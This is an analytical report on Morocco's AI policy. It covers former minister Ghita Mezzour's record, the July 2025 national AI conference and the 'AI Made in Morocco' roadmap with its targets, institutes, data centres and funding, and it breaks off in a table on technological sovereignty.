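# Morocco's 2025 National Conference on Artificial Intelligence and Ghita Mezzour's Part in Moroccan AI Policy

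## Ghita Mezzour's ministry and her statements on AI

Ghita Mezzour is a Moroccan specialist in artificial intelligence (AI) who served as minister delegate for digital transition and administrative reform from 7 October 2021 to 23 October 2024. She had been out of government for eight months when Morocco held its national conference on AI, the Assises nationales de l'intelligence artificielle, on 1 and 2 July 2025. Her former ministry organised the conference under her successor, Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni. The published programme does not list her, but it does list the industry minister, Ryad Mezzour, who shares her surname.

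Mezzour opened an AI forum in October 2023 under almost the same name as the 2025 conference, so it is easy to credit her with the later event by mistake. The Arabic words for "national conference" appear in the title of *سلا.. الوزيرة غيثة مزور تفتتح أشغال المناظرة الوطنية*, an account of the 2023 forum by the Authenticity and Modernity Party (PAM), then part of the governing coalition. They also appear in the title of the ministry's press release on the close of the 2025 conference, *بلاغ صحفي حول اختتام أشغال المناظرة الوطنية حول الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2025).

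### The office and its reach

The government formed the ministry in 2021 by putting digital development and administrative modernisation into one department. The ministry led the digitisation of public services and implemented law 55.19, which simplifies administrative procedures. In October 2026, a ministry with artificial intelligence in its name replaced it.

As a minister delegate, Mezzour worked under the head of government, then Aziz Akhannouch, and ran her portfolio on his behalf. She could convene other departments, negotiate with companies and make proposals on AI, but other bodies controlled much of what an AI policy spends money on. *Quels usages et quelles perspectives de développement de l’intelligence artificielle au Maroc ?* (2024), by the Economic, Social and Environmental Council (CESE), a public advisory body, describes how these responsibilities were divided. The higher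 education ministry set the training targets. The departments of higher education and industry launched Al Khawarizmi, a public grant programme for AI research, in 2019 with the state's digital agency and the national research centre. Even a 2024 call to set up funds for startups came from the Mohammed VI Investment Fund, with Mezzour's ministry as one of two partners.

Mezzour worked in research and teaching before taking the post. She holds a master's degree from the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne (EPFL) and a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University, and she had taught at the International University of Rabat. That background may explain why she repeatedly spoke about laboratories and skills, though many ministers without it make the same points.

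### Her record in office, 2022 to 2024

Mezzour's first notable commitment on AI followed from UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, a non-binding set of values and principles that the organisation's 193 member states adopted in November 2021. Morocco announced in March 2022 that it would apply the recommendation. Chakib Benmoussa, the education minister, made the announcement, according to North Africa Post's *Ethics and AI*. *Morocco, UNESCO Pledge to Strengthen Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (Latrech, 2022) reports that Mezzour promised a national commission would "monitor the AI situation in the country" and draw up a roadmap for putting the recommendation into effect.

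On 10 November 2022 Mezzour chaired the first meeting of a steering committee on AI ethics. Its remit was narrower than that of the national AI commission she had promised, because it covered only the application of one UNESCO text. UNESCO's *Rapport d’évaluation de l’état de préparation à l’intelligence artificielle*, published in 2024, lists the meeting among the milestones of Morocco's adherence to that text. In the report's foreword, Gabriela Ramos, a UNESCO assistant director-general, recommended that a newly created commission on the digital strategy also take charge of AI, which suggests that the commission Mezzour had promised was not yet at work.

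Mezzour's job also covered digital investment and offshoring, the business of running call centres and computer services for clients abroad. She told the upper house of parliament on 9 May 2023 that since November 2021 the ministry had signed agreements with global companies that would create more than 15,800 direct jobs, for a total investment of 1.01 billion dirhams (PAM, *الوزيرة غيثة مزور*, 2023). After a hearing with the outsourcing company Intelcia in March 2024, CESE noted that customer service employs tens of thousands of people in Morocco and that chatbots and voice assistants could change it deeply, although companies in the sector still saw AI mainly as a help to their human agents.

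Njoya (2023), in *Morocco*, reported that Mezzour met Eric Falt, the director of UNESCO's Maghreb office, on 16 June 2023 to discuss support for Morocco's work on digital policy and AI. The ministry and Falt's office opened their forum in Salé, next to Rabat, on 23 October 2023, exactly a year before Mezzour left office. The forum's title translates as "Responsible use and development of artificial intelligence in Morocco: towards a shared and comprehensive vision".

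The fullest account of her opening speech is diplomatie.ma's *Morocco Pioneers Ethical AI Implementation with Dedicated System Ambitions*. The "dedicated system" in the headline probably means an ecosystem of companies, laboratories and rules rather than a piece of software. Mezzour said the system would bring new services, jobs and better skills. She pointed to research centres in Oujda, Rabat, Fez and Benguerir, and said her ministry was working to let startups and the outsourcing industry profit from the technology. She also said Morocco needed "a comprehensive ethical framework" to make full use of AI. PAM summarised her argument in much the same way.

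She names no particular danger in either account. Mounir Bensalah, the secretary-general of the National Human Rights Council, raised concerns at the same event about privacy, stereotypes and discrimination, above all against women. He also cited a warning by Michelle Bachelet, the former UN human rights chief, that AI could have "negative, and even catastrophic, effects". His council had published 76 recommendations and 10 guidelines on AI and human rights in December 2022.

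The forum lasted two days, and neither account mentions a decision, a budget or a deadline. The cooperation with UNESCO produced the readiness report, which the two partners presented in Rabat on 17 May 2024. The report assesses Morocco's laws, society, research, economy and infrastructure, and ends with recommendations for a future AI strategy. UNESCO had already tried the method in four pilot countries. In Morocco, its team consulted more than 300 people from some fifty institutions.

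Mezzour's remarks at the presentation were her most ambitious. She said that AI could raise productivity in every sector and improve services for citizens and businesses. With support for startups, more research and specialised companies from abroad, Morocco could become a "major producer in this field", in the words of North Africa Post's *UNESCO presents Morocco’s AI Readiness Assessment Report*. According to the article, she said of the risks only that AI "presents several challenges". Ramos, not Mezzour, called Morocco the first African and Arab country to apply the recommendation that day, as PAM's *مساعِدة المديرة العام لليونسكو* (2024) also recorded.

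Digital Morocco 2030, the national digital strategy, came out in September 2024, a month before Mezzour's departure. It covers online public services, the digital economy and digital inclusion, and the later AI plans are part of it. At the May presentation, Mezzour had already described the readiness report as part of the national digital strategy and said the purpose was to improve public services. This made AI part of a wider programme rather than the subject of a separate strategy, which the Council had called for in June.

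### What Morocco had and lacked when she left

CESE adopted its opinion on AI unanimously on 27 June 2024, four months before the handover. The opinion is a good inventory of what Mezzour left to her successor, Seghrouchni, partly because CESE had heard from both of them. It questioned Mezzour's ministry in November 2023, and it heard Seghrouchni as an expert when she headed AI Movement, the AI centre at Mohammed VI Polytechnic University.

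Morocco had no law on AI, but UNESCO judged its general statutes on electronic transactions, cybercrime, consumer protection and personal data a solid base. The Council, however, found that Morocco was struggling to act on its commitments, which included accepting the UNESCO recommendation and backing a UN resolution on safe AI in March 2024, because no institution or rule existed to enforce them. It called the missing framework a major obstacle, citing its hearing of Mezzour's ministry, held within weeks of the Salé forum. UNESCO identified two more specific gaps, the lack of a liability regime for damage caused by AI systems and the lack of rules on how the state should buy them. Both bodies wanted law 09-08 on personal data updated.

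Ramos and the Council seem to contradict each other on data. In May 2024 Ramos praised Morocco's open data policies as exemplary, and her organisation's report cites the country's rank of 35th out of 195 from Open Data Watch, a group that grades official statistics. Six weeks later the Council described the release of public data as sluggish, despite a law on access to information (law 31-13). Both can be right, because a country may publish good statistical tables and still withhold detailed administrative records. The Council's complaint matters more for AI, since developers need those records to build medical or agricultural tools.

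The government planned to raise the number of digital graduates from 8,000 to 22,500 by 2027. Moroccan researchers' AI publications rose from 89 in 2012 to 1,123 in 2022, according to OECD data in the UNESCO report. But CESE found too few qualified teachers at every level, which put the graduate plan in doubt. It proposed retraining mathematicians and other scientists to teach AI. It also found that research was scattered and poorly connected to industry. Al Khawarizmi had funded 45 projects with about 50 million dirhams, an average of just over a million each.

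Morocco had the most powerful supercomputer in Africa, as well as national data centres, but UNESCO thought AI would need far more advanced data-hosting capacity. The Council urged the administration to choose cloud services (computing rented over a network) for all its new information systems. It also wanted faster adoption of the cloud for heavy computation.

AI startups were short of funding. The investment charter, which sets out the state's support for investors, reserved its higher bonuses for projects that created more than 50 stable jobs or invested more than 50 million dirhams. An AI startup with a dozen engineers meets neither condition. The Council added that most existing funds financed companies only at their first stage.

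These findings suggest that the talk of a "major producer" was ambitious. Morocco ranked 88th out of 193 countries in the consultancy Oxford Insights' 2023 index of government readiness for AI, which UNESCO reproduced. Egypt was 62nd, Tunisia 81st and Algeria 120th. The Council was more selective, advising Morocco to concentrate on two or three sectors, perhaps education, health and agriculture. It also advised developing a language model in darija, the Arabic that Moroccans speak, so that people with little schooling could use AI too. It wanted a body under the head of government to write and steer a national AI strategy, which a minister delegate could not settle alone.

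### Her views since leaving government

Mezzour now heads DecisiveAI, a consultancy she founded. In July 2026 she appeared on a programme of the Moroccan news site Médias24 to discuss her time in government and AI's effect on employment. *Ghita Mezzour : "Il ne faut pas mettre toutes les vagues de licenciements"* (Fassi Fihri, 2026) reports that she warned against hasty layoffs in the name of AI and urged Moroccan companies to make better use of the technology. According to *Ghita Mezzour* (Elmarhar, 2026), she argued that it is a mistake to attribute all job cuts to AI, because slower growth, restructuring and changed business priorities also contribute. She recommended that companies adopt AI faster and train their employees.

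Elmarhar printed three figures beside her argument, all from a survey that Médias24 had published in June:

| Share of companies | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 9.5% | Companies considering layoffs in certain departments |
| 28.1% | Companies expecting to hire fewer people |
| 15.9% | Companies reporting that AI has already replaced or transformed some positions |

None of these figures counts lost jobs. The 9.5% were considering layoffs and had not necessarily made any, and the 15.9% combines posts that disappeared with posts whose tasks changed. The sample was also modest. Médias24's *IA et emploi* (2026) reports that 327 company representatives, most of them in human resources, answered for their own employers in a survey run with the recruitment partner DRH.ma. If the percentages cover all 327, about 31 were considering layoffs and about 92 expected to hire less.

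The survey neither proves nor refutes Mezzour's point about causes, since an employer who blames AI for a hiring freeze may also be short of orders. It suggests that the pressure was affecting new applicants more than existing staff, a problem that a warning against hasty layoffs does not address. Mezzour also has a commercial interest that she did not have as a minister, since she now sells advice on AI while telling companies to adopt it faster.

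## The national conference of July 2025

The ministry convened the conference under the patronage of King Mohammed VI, with the theme "An efficient and ethical AI strategy serving our society". The purpose was to outline a national strategy for sovereign AI, according to the ministry's June press release, reprinted in Jumelages-Partenariats' *Morocco/Les premières Assises nationales de l'Intelligence artificielle, July 1-2 in Rabat* (2025). Sovereign AI means AI whose data, computing and models a state can control, or replace without depending on a foreign supplier.

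The conference took place at a Mohammed VI Polytechnic University (UM6P) campus that some accounts place in Rabat and others in neighbouring Salé. UM6P calls it its Rabat campus, while Yabiladi's *Morocco launches first national conference on ethical AI strategy* (2025) puts the university in Salé. Rboub's *National Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2025) reports that the sessions were held in the new premises of AI Movement, Seghrouchni's former centre.

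The Ministry of Digital Transition and Administrative Reform built the programme around 13 subjects: administrative reform, education, health, agriculture and fisheries, industry, sport, culture, media and democracy, security and sovereignty, international cooperation, governance and ethics, startups, and infrastructure and investment. The first day was mainly for sector sessions and startup demonstrations, and the second for politics and international cooperation. According to the ministry's closing press release, 130 speakers from 35 countries took part, more than 2,000 people attended and 30 startups exhibited.

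The 2025 conference brought several ministers into one discussion of what AI could do in their departments. The North Africa Post's *Morocco charts digital future at first national AI summit* called it Morocco's first national-level dialogue exclusively about AI, but that overlooks Mezzour's 2023 forum.

The programme does not reliably show who spoke. It listed Akhannouch in the plenary hall for the opening, but he sent a video message. It also listed nine ministers and the head of the employers' association for a joint session, but the press quoted only four of those ministers: Ryad Mezzour (industry), Mohamed Saad Berrada (education), Younes Sekkouri (employment) and Leila Benali (energy). The press accounts do not quote the health and agriculture ministers, who were also due to speak.

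### The opening speeches

The fullest account of Akhannouch's message is La Vie éco's *Akhannouch*. He said the government wanted an effective and ethical national AI strategy, and he gave three figures from Digital Morocco 2030: a budget of 11 billion dirhams, 100,000 young people trained, and 240,000 job opportunities created by 2030. The budget covers the whole digital strategy, and the accounts of the speech do not give AI's share. Born2Invest's *Morocco Charts a Citizen-Centered Path for Ethical and Inclusive AI*, a translated article from the Moroccan outlet Les Éco, gives the impression that the money is for AI.

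The training and employment figures are therefore existing government targets, and the conference added no new money to reach them. Meeting the training target also depends on overcoming the shortage of teachers that CESE had found.

Akhannouch described some of AI's benefits as already achieved. He said AI had contributed greatly to earlier diagnosis of disease and credited it with better water management and higher farm output. In education, he said, it offered teaching tools that help reduce dropout rates. La Vie éco's account names no Moroccan hospital, farm or school where this had happened. Berrada was more cautious that day, describing AI in Moroccan schools as "embryonic".

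The head of government expected trouble in software development and logistics in particular, because companies that do not adopt AI may lose out to competitors that do. He also warned that AI directly threatens some professions, since it can outperform people at certain tasks. He proposed investing in education, research and training, but made no promise to workers who lose their jobs.

In her opening speech, Seghrouchni argued that the state should treat AI as a core responsibility rather than a secondary technical tool, according to Yabiladi's *Morocco embraces AI for national sovereignty and development*. She said AI was already changing social protection, education, health, finance and urban planning, and therefore affected how fair and reliable public decisions are. She wanted the administration to give up outdated ways of working and be ready to redirect national strategies, including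 Digital Morocco 2030, towards full use of AI. She also linked AI to sovereignty because she saw it as an arena in which countries are redefining the global balance of power.

The two halves of this argument are in tension. If AI is already here, the quickest response is to buy systems that work, many of which are foreign. Building Moroccan ones would give the state more control but take longer. La Vie éco's *Digital Sovereignty* reports that Martin Tisné, who heads AI Collaborative, an organisation that promotes AI in the public interest, recommended open-source AI and good data in Arabic and French. This would be a partial solution, because a ministry can adapt an open model and run it on its own machines, although it would still need the hardware. Mohamed El Kettani, the head of Attijariwafa Bank, went further and called for national control over critical AI technologies and the governance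 of data.

Seghrouchni also said that AI could either deepen inequality or reduce it, and that she hoped it would advance social justice, but she attached no measure to that hope. She spoke of programmes to produce more digital graduates, retrain workers and support startups, though press accounts include no new figures for them. Her firmest announcement was a draft law on digital governance.

### The joint session of ministers

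Ryad Mezzour said AI was bringing productivity gains of up to 3% a month in fields such as engineering and customer service, according to The North Africa Post. Compounded over a year, 3% a month comes to almost 43%. A company might achieve that for a short time on a narrow task, but it is hard to believe for a whole sector, and the article cites no company or study. If it were true of customer service, it could also threaten the jobs of Morocco's call-centre workers, since an employer could handle the same number of calls with far fewer people.

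Benali argued that AI depends on energy because servers and data centres cannot run without it. She said Morocco planned to double its capacity to produce what press reports call "unconventional energy", presumably renewables, in less than five years, adding as much as it had built over the previous thirty. The plan covered the whole energy sector, and the accounts include no figure for how much of the new capacity would go to data centres. She hoped that cheap low-carbon power and skilled people would make Morocco a major technology centre.

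Sekkouri expected AI to raise productivity and better match workers' skills to employers' needs. He also described the government's role as giving AI a legal framework that would free society's potential (Benamara, 2025, *Morocco Emphasizes Training and Ethical Framework for AI Revolution*).

Chakib Alj, the president of the employers' association, the CGEM, told the session that the national AI strategy was well defined but that Morocco urgently needed to carry it out. However, the organisers had called the conference to define such a strategy, and it closed with a request for a roadmap. Alj may have meant Digital Morocco 2030. Seghrouchni had acknowledged a similar concern about implementation in the June press release, where she called implementing the conference's ideas "the next challenge".

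Alj also accepted that AI would destroy jobs in some sectors, though he thought it would speed up development overall. He asked for more engineers and wanted the country to copy the model of 1337, a Moroccan coding school, more widely. He urged companies to do more to train future staff.

### Ethics, trust and the draft law

The first plenary after the ministers' session covered the governance of trustworthy AI. The ministry's programme lists five speakers. Mohamed El Hajoui is the government's secretary general. Brigadier General Mostafa Rabii heads the DGSSI, the state's directorate for information systems security, and Omar Seghrouchni heads the CNDP, the data protection authority. Mohammed Tawfik Mouline and Mohammed Benhammou run institutes for strategic studies.

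The panel suited the subject, but the press accounts do not quote El Hajoui, Rabii or Omar Seghrouchni. This report must therefore rely on the opening speeches and the draft law for the government's commitments on trust.

Akhannouch said AI works only "within a framework of trust", by which he meant protecting data and preventing harmful and unethical uses. He warned of misinformation and manipulated data and, according to Rboub, also mentioned bias and errors in algorithms. He called for clear rules and for governments, companies, universities and civil society to share in governing the technology. In the published accounts, he does not set a date for the rules or name an institution to write them.

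The draft law was more concrete. La Vie éco reports that the ministry was developing it with the CNDP, the DGSSI, the national police (DGSN) and the state's digital agency (ADD). It would govern AI in public services, and it had three main parts:

- Agencies would have to explain the logic behind the decisions of their automated systems.
- Citizens would have the right to understand a decision made with AI and to challenge it.
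- Ethical standards would put justice, fairness and non-discrimination ahead of technical performance.

The ministry also wanted human judgement to come first. If a system turned down a family's application for social support, for example, the agency would have to explain why, the family could object, and an official would make the final decision. The ministry acknowledged obstacles, including biased algorithms, opaque systems and a shortage of digital skills in the public sector. The skills shortage may matter most, because an official who does not understand a system cannot explain its decisions or judge when to overrule it.

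La Vie éco's description only partly addresses accountability. It includes a right for citizens to object but does not specify who would hear the objection, how quickly, or what would happen to an agency that ignored it. It also does not mention liability or public purchasing, the two gaps UNESCO had identified. A law on public services would not cover a bank that uses an algorithm to refuse a loan or an employer that uses one to reject a candidate.

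Hicham El Habti, the president of UM6P, said the major powers should not have a monopoly on regulating AI, and that countries of the South had a strategic interest in shaping global norms. He wanted these countries to rely on scientific rigour, interdisciplinary work and strong partnerships.

Neither the programme nor the press accounts mention extreme or catastrophic risks, such as a loss of human control over AI or its use to make weapons capable of mass killing. Akhannouch's remark that AI can surpass people at some tasks was about employment. The warning of "catastrophic" effects that Bensalah had quoted at the 2023 forum was about human rights. A speaker may still have raised extreme risks without a journalist reporting it, since the programme included round tables on cybersecurity and public security, and a closing plenary on whether the world would choose multilateralism or an AI race.

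### Public-sector uses

Many uses of AI in public services came up in speakers' remarks and in the closing recommendations. The table shows the stage each had reached, based on how the speakers and the press described it.

| Sector | Use | Stage in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Schools | Recording absences from photographed lists, to help find pupils who are dropping out | Piloted |
| Schools | Planning how many school buildings the country needs | Proposed |
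| Schools | Adapting lessons to each pupil and drawing up support plans | Proposed |
| Health | Diagnosing disease early, especially in underserved regions | Proposed |
| Farming | Monitoring and managing water to protect food supplies | Proposed |
| Administration | Improving services and simplifying procedures | Proposed |
| Energy | Forecasting demand and distributing electricity | Proposed |
| Transport | Managing traffic, public transport and vehicle fleets | Proposed |
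| Cybersecurity | Detecting threats to digital infrastructure | Proposed |

None of these was clearly in routine use. Akhannouch spoke of benefits already achieved in health and farming, but without an identifiable Moroccan system, it is safer to count both as proposals.

Berrada gave the only detailed example, which Born2Invest reports. A staff member photographs the list of absent pupils, and AI enters the names into the school system. The ministry can then identify pupils who are dropping out and try to bring them back. According to the article, this was a test, but absences now enter the system, so it may have been close to normal use. The task is modest, which is probably an advantage because a school can check the result against the paper list.

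His other ideas relied on Massar, the education ministry's database, which covers nine million children and holds about ten years of records. Berrada said that only AI could use such data to plan school buildings in enough detail to avoid shortages and surpluses. This is overstated, because planners can forecast pupil numbers with ordinary statistics. The database is still valuable, but using it raises data protection concerns, since a system that predicts which children will drop out could label them unfairly. The accounts of Berrada's speech do not mention safeguards.

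In March 2025 the government and partners including UM6P had also launched a training programme for schools, with workshops for children and adolescents on AI, programming and responsible digital use.

### The eight agreements

The ministry signed eight agreements in connection with the conference. Its press release lists the partners and aims but gives no sums.

| Partner | Stated aim |
|---|---|
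| Ministry of education and sports | Share digital expertise and support digital change in schools and sport |
| Current AI | Make Morocco a founding member that helps to fund work on linguistic diversity, health and accountability |
| Ministry of energy transition | Build sovereign infrastructure, including data centres that run on green energy |
| UM6P | Cooperate on data management, training and careers for students and researchers |
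| Digital Cooperation Organization | Ease access to project funding and share expertise |
| UN Development Programme (UNDP) | Promote digital inclusion and sustainable development in Africa and the Arab world |
| Crédit Agricole | Bring online services and training to rural people and digitise small farm projects |
| Higher education ministry and authorities in the Oriental region | Create the Al Jazari institute in Nador |

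Current AI is an international partnership for AI in the public interest, launched at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. The agreement with Current AI followed from Morocco's signature of the Paris charter on ethical AI, and it is the only one of the eight agreements in which the press release describes Morocco as a funder. It was probably the memorandum that Tisné had called imminent in his speech.

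UNDP's agreement is the only one for which a sum later became public. UNDP (2025) described it as support for digital public services, responsible AI and the institutions to regulate it. A later project document for the same initiative, the Digital for Sustainable Development Hub, set a budget of 38 million US dollars over three years. According to UNDP, Morocco would pay 8 million of that and UNDP would contribute 1 million in kind, leaving 29 million to come from other sources.

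The Al Jazari institute was the most tangible project. PAM reports that Seghrouchni signed the memorandum on 2 July with higher education minister Azeddine El Midaoui and the president of the Oriental regional council. They planned a centre of excellence that would offer certified courses and encourage applied research. Morocco also signed an agreement with the Digital Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body based in Saudi Arabia. Digital Policy Alert's *Morocco and the Digital Cooperation Organisation signed Memorandum of Understanding* dates this agreement to 3 July, a day after the conference closed, but also says it was signed during the conference.

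Three of the eight agreements were with other Moroccan ministries. As a minister delegate, Seghrouchni could not give orders to the education or energy minister, so she needed their consent in some form.

### The recommendations

Seghrouchni presented the recommendations at the close. Participants mainly asked for a national AI roadmap setting out objectives, priorities and ethical rules in line with international standards, according to La Vie éco's *AI Summit*. They also wanted laws governing how AI is developed and used, to protect privacy and ensure transparency and accountability. This went further than the draft law, which covered only public services. Separate ethical guidelines would address discrimination and job losses.

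Several recommendations were about the means to build AI in Morocco. Participants asked for:

- secure national data platforms, with strict protection of personal data
- data centres with powerful computers for research
- more investment in research and more partnerships between the state and companies
- incentives and technical help for small businesses, and specialised incubators for startups
- national and pan-African AI research centres.

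They also wanted AI to help preserve Morocco's languages and culture. That is less specific than CESE's proposal for a language model in darija.

The published summaries give no budget, deadline or responsible institution for any of these points. A recommendation to build data centres, for example, is hard to act on until someone decides how many to build, where to put them and who will pay. The North Africa Post nevertheless wrote that observers widely saw the event as a shift from theoretical discussion to "actionable strategies". The conference also covered 13 areas, although CESE had advised choosing two or three, and the summaries do not mention the steering body that CESE had wanted.

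The ministry said it would carry out the recommendations as part of a comprehensive national plan for AI. In January 2026 it held an event on "AI Made in Morocco", which MWN Lifestyle's *Digital Sovereignty Rabat Charts Course Toward AI Made in Morocco* (2026) described as building on the conference's momentum.

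## AI Made in Morocco and the roadmap to 2030

"AI Made in Morocco" is the ministry's name for its effort to design AI in Morocco and not only buy it from abroad. Seghrouchni launched it at a forum in Rabat on 12 January 2026, together with Morocco AI 2030, a roadmap with targets for the end of the decade. Officials and journalists often use the two names interchangeably.

### The slogan and its meaning

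The slogan probably does not date from the July 2025 conference. It does not appear in the conference programme from Morocco's Ministry of Digital Transition and Administration Reform (2025), in which Seghrouchni wrote of Morocco's "strategic autonomy" in AI. La Vie éco reported calls for sovereign AI at the conference, but not the slogan. Someone may have used it in a session that no journalist covered, but its earliest prominent use is in the title of the January forum.

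Seghrouchni described the idea behind "AI Made in Morocco" before the phrase came into use. In November 2025 she told a conference on digital platforms that sovereignty means controlling one's data, producing one's technologies and protecting one's infrastructure, according to the Conseil de la Concurrence's *Synthèse de la Séance Inaugurale*. In an April 2026 interview with the Moroccan magazine Challenge, she described "AI Made in Morocco" as developing useful systems suited to Moroccan conditions while keeping control of data, infrastructure and skills. By that definition, a system built on a foreign model could still count as Moroccan.

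In October 2026 she gave a lecture under the slogan in Tangier to AUSIM, an association of information-system users. She called digital sovereignty "invisible sovereignty" and urged the country to move faster, the state news agency MAP reported. In *IA : le Maroc veut être aussi du côté des concepteurs*, Senhaji (2026) explained the slogan to mean that Morocco wants to be among the technology's designers, not only its users. This meaning is more demanding than the April definition, because a country can control a system it did not design.

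Ahmed Rahhou took over the portfolio later that month. He told parliament in November that carrying out the roadmap would remain a priority, according to Naim (2026), in *Morocco Plans AI Push to Transform Public Services, Support Businesses*.

### The plan and its timetable

The roadmap has ten programmes under three headings: sovereignty and trust, innovation and competitiveness, and adoption and influence. Some of its main parts predate the conference, although the government presented the roadmap as a strategy drawn from the conference's results. More than a month before the conference, Kassouwi (2025) reported in *Morocco Anchors ‘Digital 2030’ Strategy in AI* that Seghrouchni had told parliament about a new AI directorate, 12 regional AI institutes and a digital hub backed by UNDP.

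*المغرب للذكاء الاصطناعي 2030* (بنزين, 2026) lists three main targets for 2030: adding 100 billion dirhams to gross domestic product (GDP) through AI, creating 50,000 direct and indirect jobs, and training and certifying 200,000 people. L'Economiste's *AI made in Morocco is on the move* reported that Seghrouchni also wanted Morocco to be among the world's top 50 countries in AI by then. Morocco ranked 88th in the government readiness index in 2023 and climbed 14 places in the 2025 edition.

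Industries.ma's *Artificial Intelligence* gives the fullest account of the timetable:

| Part | Early steps | Later steps |
|---|---|---|
| Law and trust | A digital law and an AI framework in 2025–2026 | A trust label from 2027, and alignment with international frameworks by 2029–2030 |
| Computing | Moving public bodies to the cloud in 2025–2027, a 50-megawatt data centre, and a larger centre in Benguerir | A 500-megawatt campus towards 2030 |
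| Public data | A shared code library and 20 essential links between computer systems | Agencies stop asking people for information that the state already holds |
| Language models | A first test version in darija and Amazigh (Berber) | Large-scale training, use in public services, and exports by 2029–2030 |
| Institutes | A coordinating centre in Rabat | Institutes in all 12 regions that can finance themselves |
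| Startups | A venture fund and help for new companies | National technology champions |

The ministry presented its progress in Rabat on 8 September 2026 and said the roadmap was entering a new phase of implementation. El Khyat (2026), in *Morocco is officially entering its AI era*, listed Idarati AI, an assistant for administrative procedures, among the first concrete projects. She also reported the launch of a "sovereign AI marketplace" for AI tools that run on infrastructure under Moroccan control. Le Matin's *Le Maroc pose les premières briques de son infrastructure nationale d’IA* (2026) described the country as laying the first bricks of its AI infrastructure, which is fair because most of what the ministry presented was still to be built.

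### Institutes and training

The Al Jazari institutes are meant to offer training, do applied research, share computing and data, and help new companies. The coordinating centre, Jazari Root, is due to have a 20-hectare campus and a 50-megawatt data centre (Njoya (2026), in *Morocco Targets $11 Billion in Additional GDP From AI by 2030*). Seghrouchni launched Jazari Root at the January forum, where the ministry also signed partnership agreements with other ministries and national and international institutions (Onyeagoro (2026), in *Morocco Launches “AI Made in Morocco” Event to Accelerate National AI Strategy*).

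By September the ministry had named the first four institutes: Jazari Root itself and three others for smart cities, education technology and industry. The news site iAfrica reported that three ministries and several universities had signed the founding agreement for the industry institute at a seminar in Fez. Two months later, El Khyat (2026) wrote in *Morocco has 2.5 billion DH plan for AI startups* that four parts of the network were expected to start operating "in the near future". The January launch therefore seems to have created an institution that did not yet have a working laboratory.

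Jazari Root's planned work includes software that reads documents, tools that remove personal details from data, and language technology in Arabic, French, darija and Amazigh. It would also test AI systems under Moroccan conditions, which may prove its most useful task because a ministry that cannot test a product has to rely on the seller's claims.

Seghrouchni told Challenge that 22,649 students were already enrolled in digital courses, but the target of 22,500 was for graduates. More encouragingly, the state had already chosen 350 recipients for the 550 doctoral grants it plans by 2027. Industries.ma describes them as doctoral students who also teach, so they could ease the teacher shortage that CESE had found. JobInTech, a retraining programme, aims for 15,000 learners over three years. More than 2,900 had started in its first nine months, compared with the 3,750 needed for an even pace.

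It is less clear who counts toward the target of 200,000 trained people. Some reports describe them as graduates, but بنزين's account says the plan also includes children in introductory AI programmes. A separate partnership with the national football federation is meant to reach about 200,000 young athletes aged 8 to 18. If these athletes count, the ministry could meet almost the whole target with introductory courses for children, which would do little for employers by 2030. The other training figures in Industries.ma are much smaller, at 2,500 people in 2025 and later 14,000 in total.

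### Data centres, language models and money for startups

The ministry wants to raise Morocco's data-centre capacity to nearly 1,000 megawatts. Capacity here means the electricity a data centre can draw, which limits how many computers it can run. The largest project is a campus of about 100 hectares in Dakhla, in the disputed territory of Western Sahara. It would run entirely on renewable energy and grow in stages to about 500 megawatts.

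A 50-megawatt centre in Rabat would bring the total to 550 megawatts. The remaining 450 or so would have to come from the enlarged Benguerir centre and other projects. One private project, a 20-megawatt AI data centre near Casablanca, had only entered early design in October 2026 (Daoudi, 2026, *FiveNines Group Leads Development of 20MW AI Data Center Near Casablanca*).

Two shared platforms are meant to make the computers useful. A national "Data Factory" would collect public data, remove personal details and prepare the rest for AI models. A "Software Factory" would let agencies reuse each other's code, which should make new systems cheaper and quicker to develop.

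The ministry's main partner for language models is the French company Mistral AI. They launched a joint research laboratory at the January forum to build prototypes, evaluate models and train Moroccan specialists. In September 2026 they released their first results as open source, including tools that support darija, according to Maroc.ma's *وزارة الانتقال الرقمي وMistral AI تطلقان حلولا للذكاء الاصطناعي تدعم الدارجة المغربية*. The tools partly answer CESE's 2024 call for a darija model, but they fall short of the national model that the roadmap promises.

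Seghrouchni told Challenge that the money for startups comes through two channels. The first is a public contribution of 400 million dirhams to venture capital funds. It works on a "first loss" basis, meaning public money absorbs losses before private investors lose anything. By April 2026 the scheme had drawn 47 applications and shortlisted nine fund managers, who together aimed to invest about 2.5 billion dirhams. If that total includes the public contribution, other investors would have to supply 2.1 billion.

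The second channel is a programme of more than 700 million dirhams to help over 800 startups in three years, an average of roughly 875,000 dirhams each. Seghrouchni said the funds would cover every stage of financing, which would address CESE's complaint that most funds stopped at the first. She described both schemes as for Moroccan startups in general, so AI companies may receive only part of the money. In November 2026 El Khyat stressed that the 2.5 billion was a sum the government wanted to mobilise, not one that startups could already apply for.

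### What 100 billion dirhams would mean

Seghrouchni put Morocco's GDP at about 170 billion dollars when she announced the target in January. Njoya converts 100 billion dirhams to about 11 billion dollars. At that rate, the calculation is:

- Morocco's GDP: about 1,545 billion dirhams
- The target as a share of GDP: 100 ÷ 1,545, or about 6.5%
- The target divided by the 50,000 planned jobs: 2 million dirhams, or about 220,000 dollars, per job

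The share would be somewhat lower in 2030, because the economy should have grown. The implied effect of AI depends on whether the 100 billion is an annual gain or a running total. If GDP in 2030 is to be 100 billion dirhams higher than it would be without AI, AI must add about 1.3 percentage points to growth every year for five years, which would be a very large effect for one technology. If the ministry means a total over five years, the average gain is only 20 billion dirhams a year.

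New AI jobs could not produce the whole gain on their own, since each would have to add 220,000 dollars a year to output, and few workers anywhere add that much. Most of the gain would have to come from existing companies and public offices becoming more productive, so the target depends more on ordinary businesses adopting AI than on the number of AI startups.

The published accounts give no method, baseline year or breakdown by sector for the 100 billion. Njoya mentions an estimate by the consultancy PwC that AI could add $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030, but a global total does not show how much Morocco would gain.

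The target may also overlap with an older one. *Moroccan Government Plans AI Roadmap to 2030, Targets $10B GDP Contribution* (Njoya, 2026) reported that Digital Morocco 2030 already aimed to contribute 10 billion dollars to GDP. If AI is part of that contribution, the new target largely repeats the old one. If the two are separate, they add up to about 21 billion dollars, more than 12% of GDP.

### How sovereign the plan is

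An AI service depends on several layers of technology, and Morocco controls some far more than others. One layer is the base model, a general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks.

| Layer | What Morocco controls or plans to control | What it needs from abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nothing in the published programmes | Advanced AI processors |
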